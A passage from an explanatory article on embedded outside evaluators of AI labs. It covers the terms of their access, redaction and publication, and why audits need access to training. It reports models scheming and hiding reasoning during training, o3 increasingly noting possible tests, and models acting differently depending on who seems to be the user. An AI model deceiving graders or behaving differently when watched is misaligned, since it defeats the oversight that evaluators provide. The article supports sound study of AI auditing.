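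The dismissals could affect audits whatever the reason for them. Embedded evaluators depend on employees who speak openly, and an employee who has watched METR's main contact lose his job may say less. In an open letter on 8 October, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR.

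### What evaluators may publish

A few days after the letter, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two anonymous people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. In September, Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), a second-hand summary, adds that Anthropic admits it approves reports by new evaluators and that OpenAI defends its redactions as protecting confidential information.

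The developers' worry is reasonable. The same small groups evaluate several competing companies, and the distillation campaigns show that copying is already common in the industry.

The facts a developer most wants to hide can be the same facts readers need to judge a model's risk. Reuters quotes a person with knowledge of past dealings with the labs who says this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model learned to deceive its graders because of how the developer scored its answers. If the developer withholds the scoring method as a trade secret, readers have to take the conclusion on trust.

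Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, objects that redactions will be commercial and political rather than technical. A rule against hiding unfavourable findings does little if the developer alone decides whether a sentence is unfavourable or proprietary. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, makes a less convincing objection. He told Krywko that a company that reserves a right to redact in its first proposal has already lost on safety. That goes too far, because a report with no redactions might tell criminals how to defeat a monitor, and no developer would agree to it.

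One partial remedy is to disclose redactions, as METR did in a footnote about the passage it removed from its gpt-oss review. Evaluators could also publish the redacted report and give the complete one to the developer's board or a regulator, so that someone with authority over the company knows what was removed.

Some of the measures against leaks would weaken the audits. The companies and evaluators have discussed having employees observe embedded teams as they work. An observer might stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but few employees would criticise a manager in front of an observer. Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but there are few qualified evaluators, and the AI Evaluator Forum wants every developer to host several evaluation organisations.

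### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internals of models. Their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards in models that OpenAI is training or using internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims: that training didn't give models an incentive to subvert control, that models don't try to do so even under hard testing, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The table compares Apollo's terms with those of the two earlier assessments and with what Charnock and colleagues propose.

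| | Anthropic, March | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI and Apollo, from November | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | One | Three | Six | Enough to cover the necessary expertise |
| Time | Three weeks | Six days | Four months | Continuous |
| Subject | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | Seven agreed questions | Four agreed claims | At least monitoring, security controls and alignment |
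| Access | Internal monitoring systems | Transcripts and staff, but no queries to the main model | Selected models and versions saved during training, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, staff | The same as employees who do similar work |
| What the developer may redact | Sensitive information | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Narrowly defined sensitive information |

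The first two assessments took roughly 15 and 18 working days of researchers' time, while Apollo's will take about 500 if its six people work full time.

METR's terms have also improved since the summer. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a long stretch of training that rewards the model for good results. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and query versions of the model saved during it. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring, which OpenAI has extended since an earlier test, described by METR in October, found gaps.

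Goodfire's work is harder to call an audit. It will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. If OpenAI is a significant Goodfire customer, the arrangement would not meet the AI Evaluator Forum's first condition.

The most unusual term bars Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This stops office rumours from appearing as findings, which matters because employees can be wrong. But suppose several engineers said that their team skipped safety reviews when a deadline was close. Apollo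 might find no records to prove it, and if OpenAI wouldn't confirm it, readers would learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. It presented the agreements as fulfilling separate commitments, the White House Accord, and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz adds that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable and that others criticised the limits on access.

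In OpenAI's defence, few employees have access to everything in a company, and Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators no more access than comparable staff have. OpenAI also describes this arrangement as a first phase. But an employee investigating a risk can usually extend the search to systems nobody considered at the start, while Apollo begins with models and data that OpenAI has selected. On these terms, Mowshowitz is right that the pledge remains unmet, even though Apollo has far better access than the Hugging Face investigators had.

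### Why Apollo wants to see the training

Most outside tests examine a finished or nearly finished model. Apollo argues that this is too late to catch some kinds of scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another aim. According to Charnock and colleagues' summary of the argument, such behaviour can increase during training and be visible for a while in the model's written reasoning. With more training, the model may stop writing the reasoning down or learn to phrase it innocently. The released version could then behave just as badly with no visible trace.

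Some evidence suggests that a model's reasoning changes during training. In one stage of o3's capabilities training, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. The last version alone would show an evaluator only the higher figure. With the versions saved during training, the evaluator could find where the rise began and examine what the model was training on at the time.

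Developers already do some of this checking, but not reliably. Anthropic reviews its training tasks for any that might reward power-seeking, but says it missed some problematic ones and hasn't measured how well the review works. Its automated alignment tests also failed to detect severe misalignment in an experimental model that readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

Apollo's argument supports earlier access more clearly than it supports working on site. A developer could provide saved versions of a model through an API, and the proposed AL1 already includes them. The training data and the rules for scoring answers are much more sensitive, so a developer might show them to evaluators in a locked room but wouldn't send them out.

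### From access to evidence

Even under the best of these agreements, evaluators can have access to a company and still learn very little, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. The Hugging Face investigators had more transcripts than three people could read in six days. Chiodo told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Goyal and colleagues found in their experiments that more queries or computing power can sometimes help an auditor more than a deeper view of the model.

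Evaluators also need a way to tell how much they have missed. At Anthropic, METR found real vulnerabilities in three weeks, but that gives little indication of how many remained. A developer could plant a few known faults and check how many the evaluators found. If they found eight out of ten, a report of no further serious problems would deserve more confidence than if they had found two.

A long stay can make evaluators less willing to criticise. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and come to think of them as friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend would give evaluators time to understand the company, but also to befriend its staff. Hosting several organisations would help, because a group that had grown too close to the staff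 would risk another group reporting what it had left out.

Models may also behave differently with embedded evaluators. In August, Transluce reported that frontier models change their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be, even on the same task. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI companies more cautiously and reason for longer. An embedded evaluator who uses a staff account could look like one of those employees. Evaluators could repeat their tests under several identities, as Transluce did, and compare the results. They can't rely on the model's reasoning to reveal the problem. Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer models no longer visibly mention whom they have recognised.
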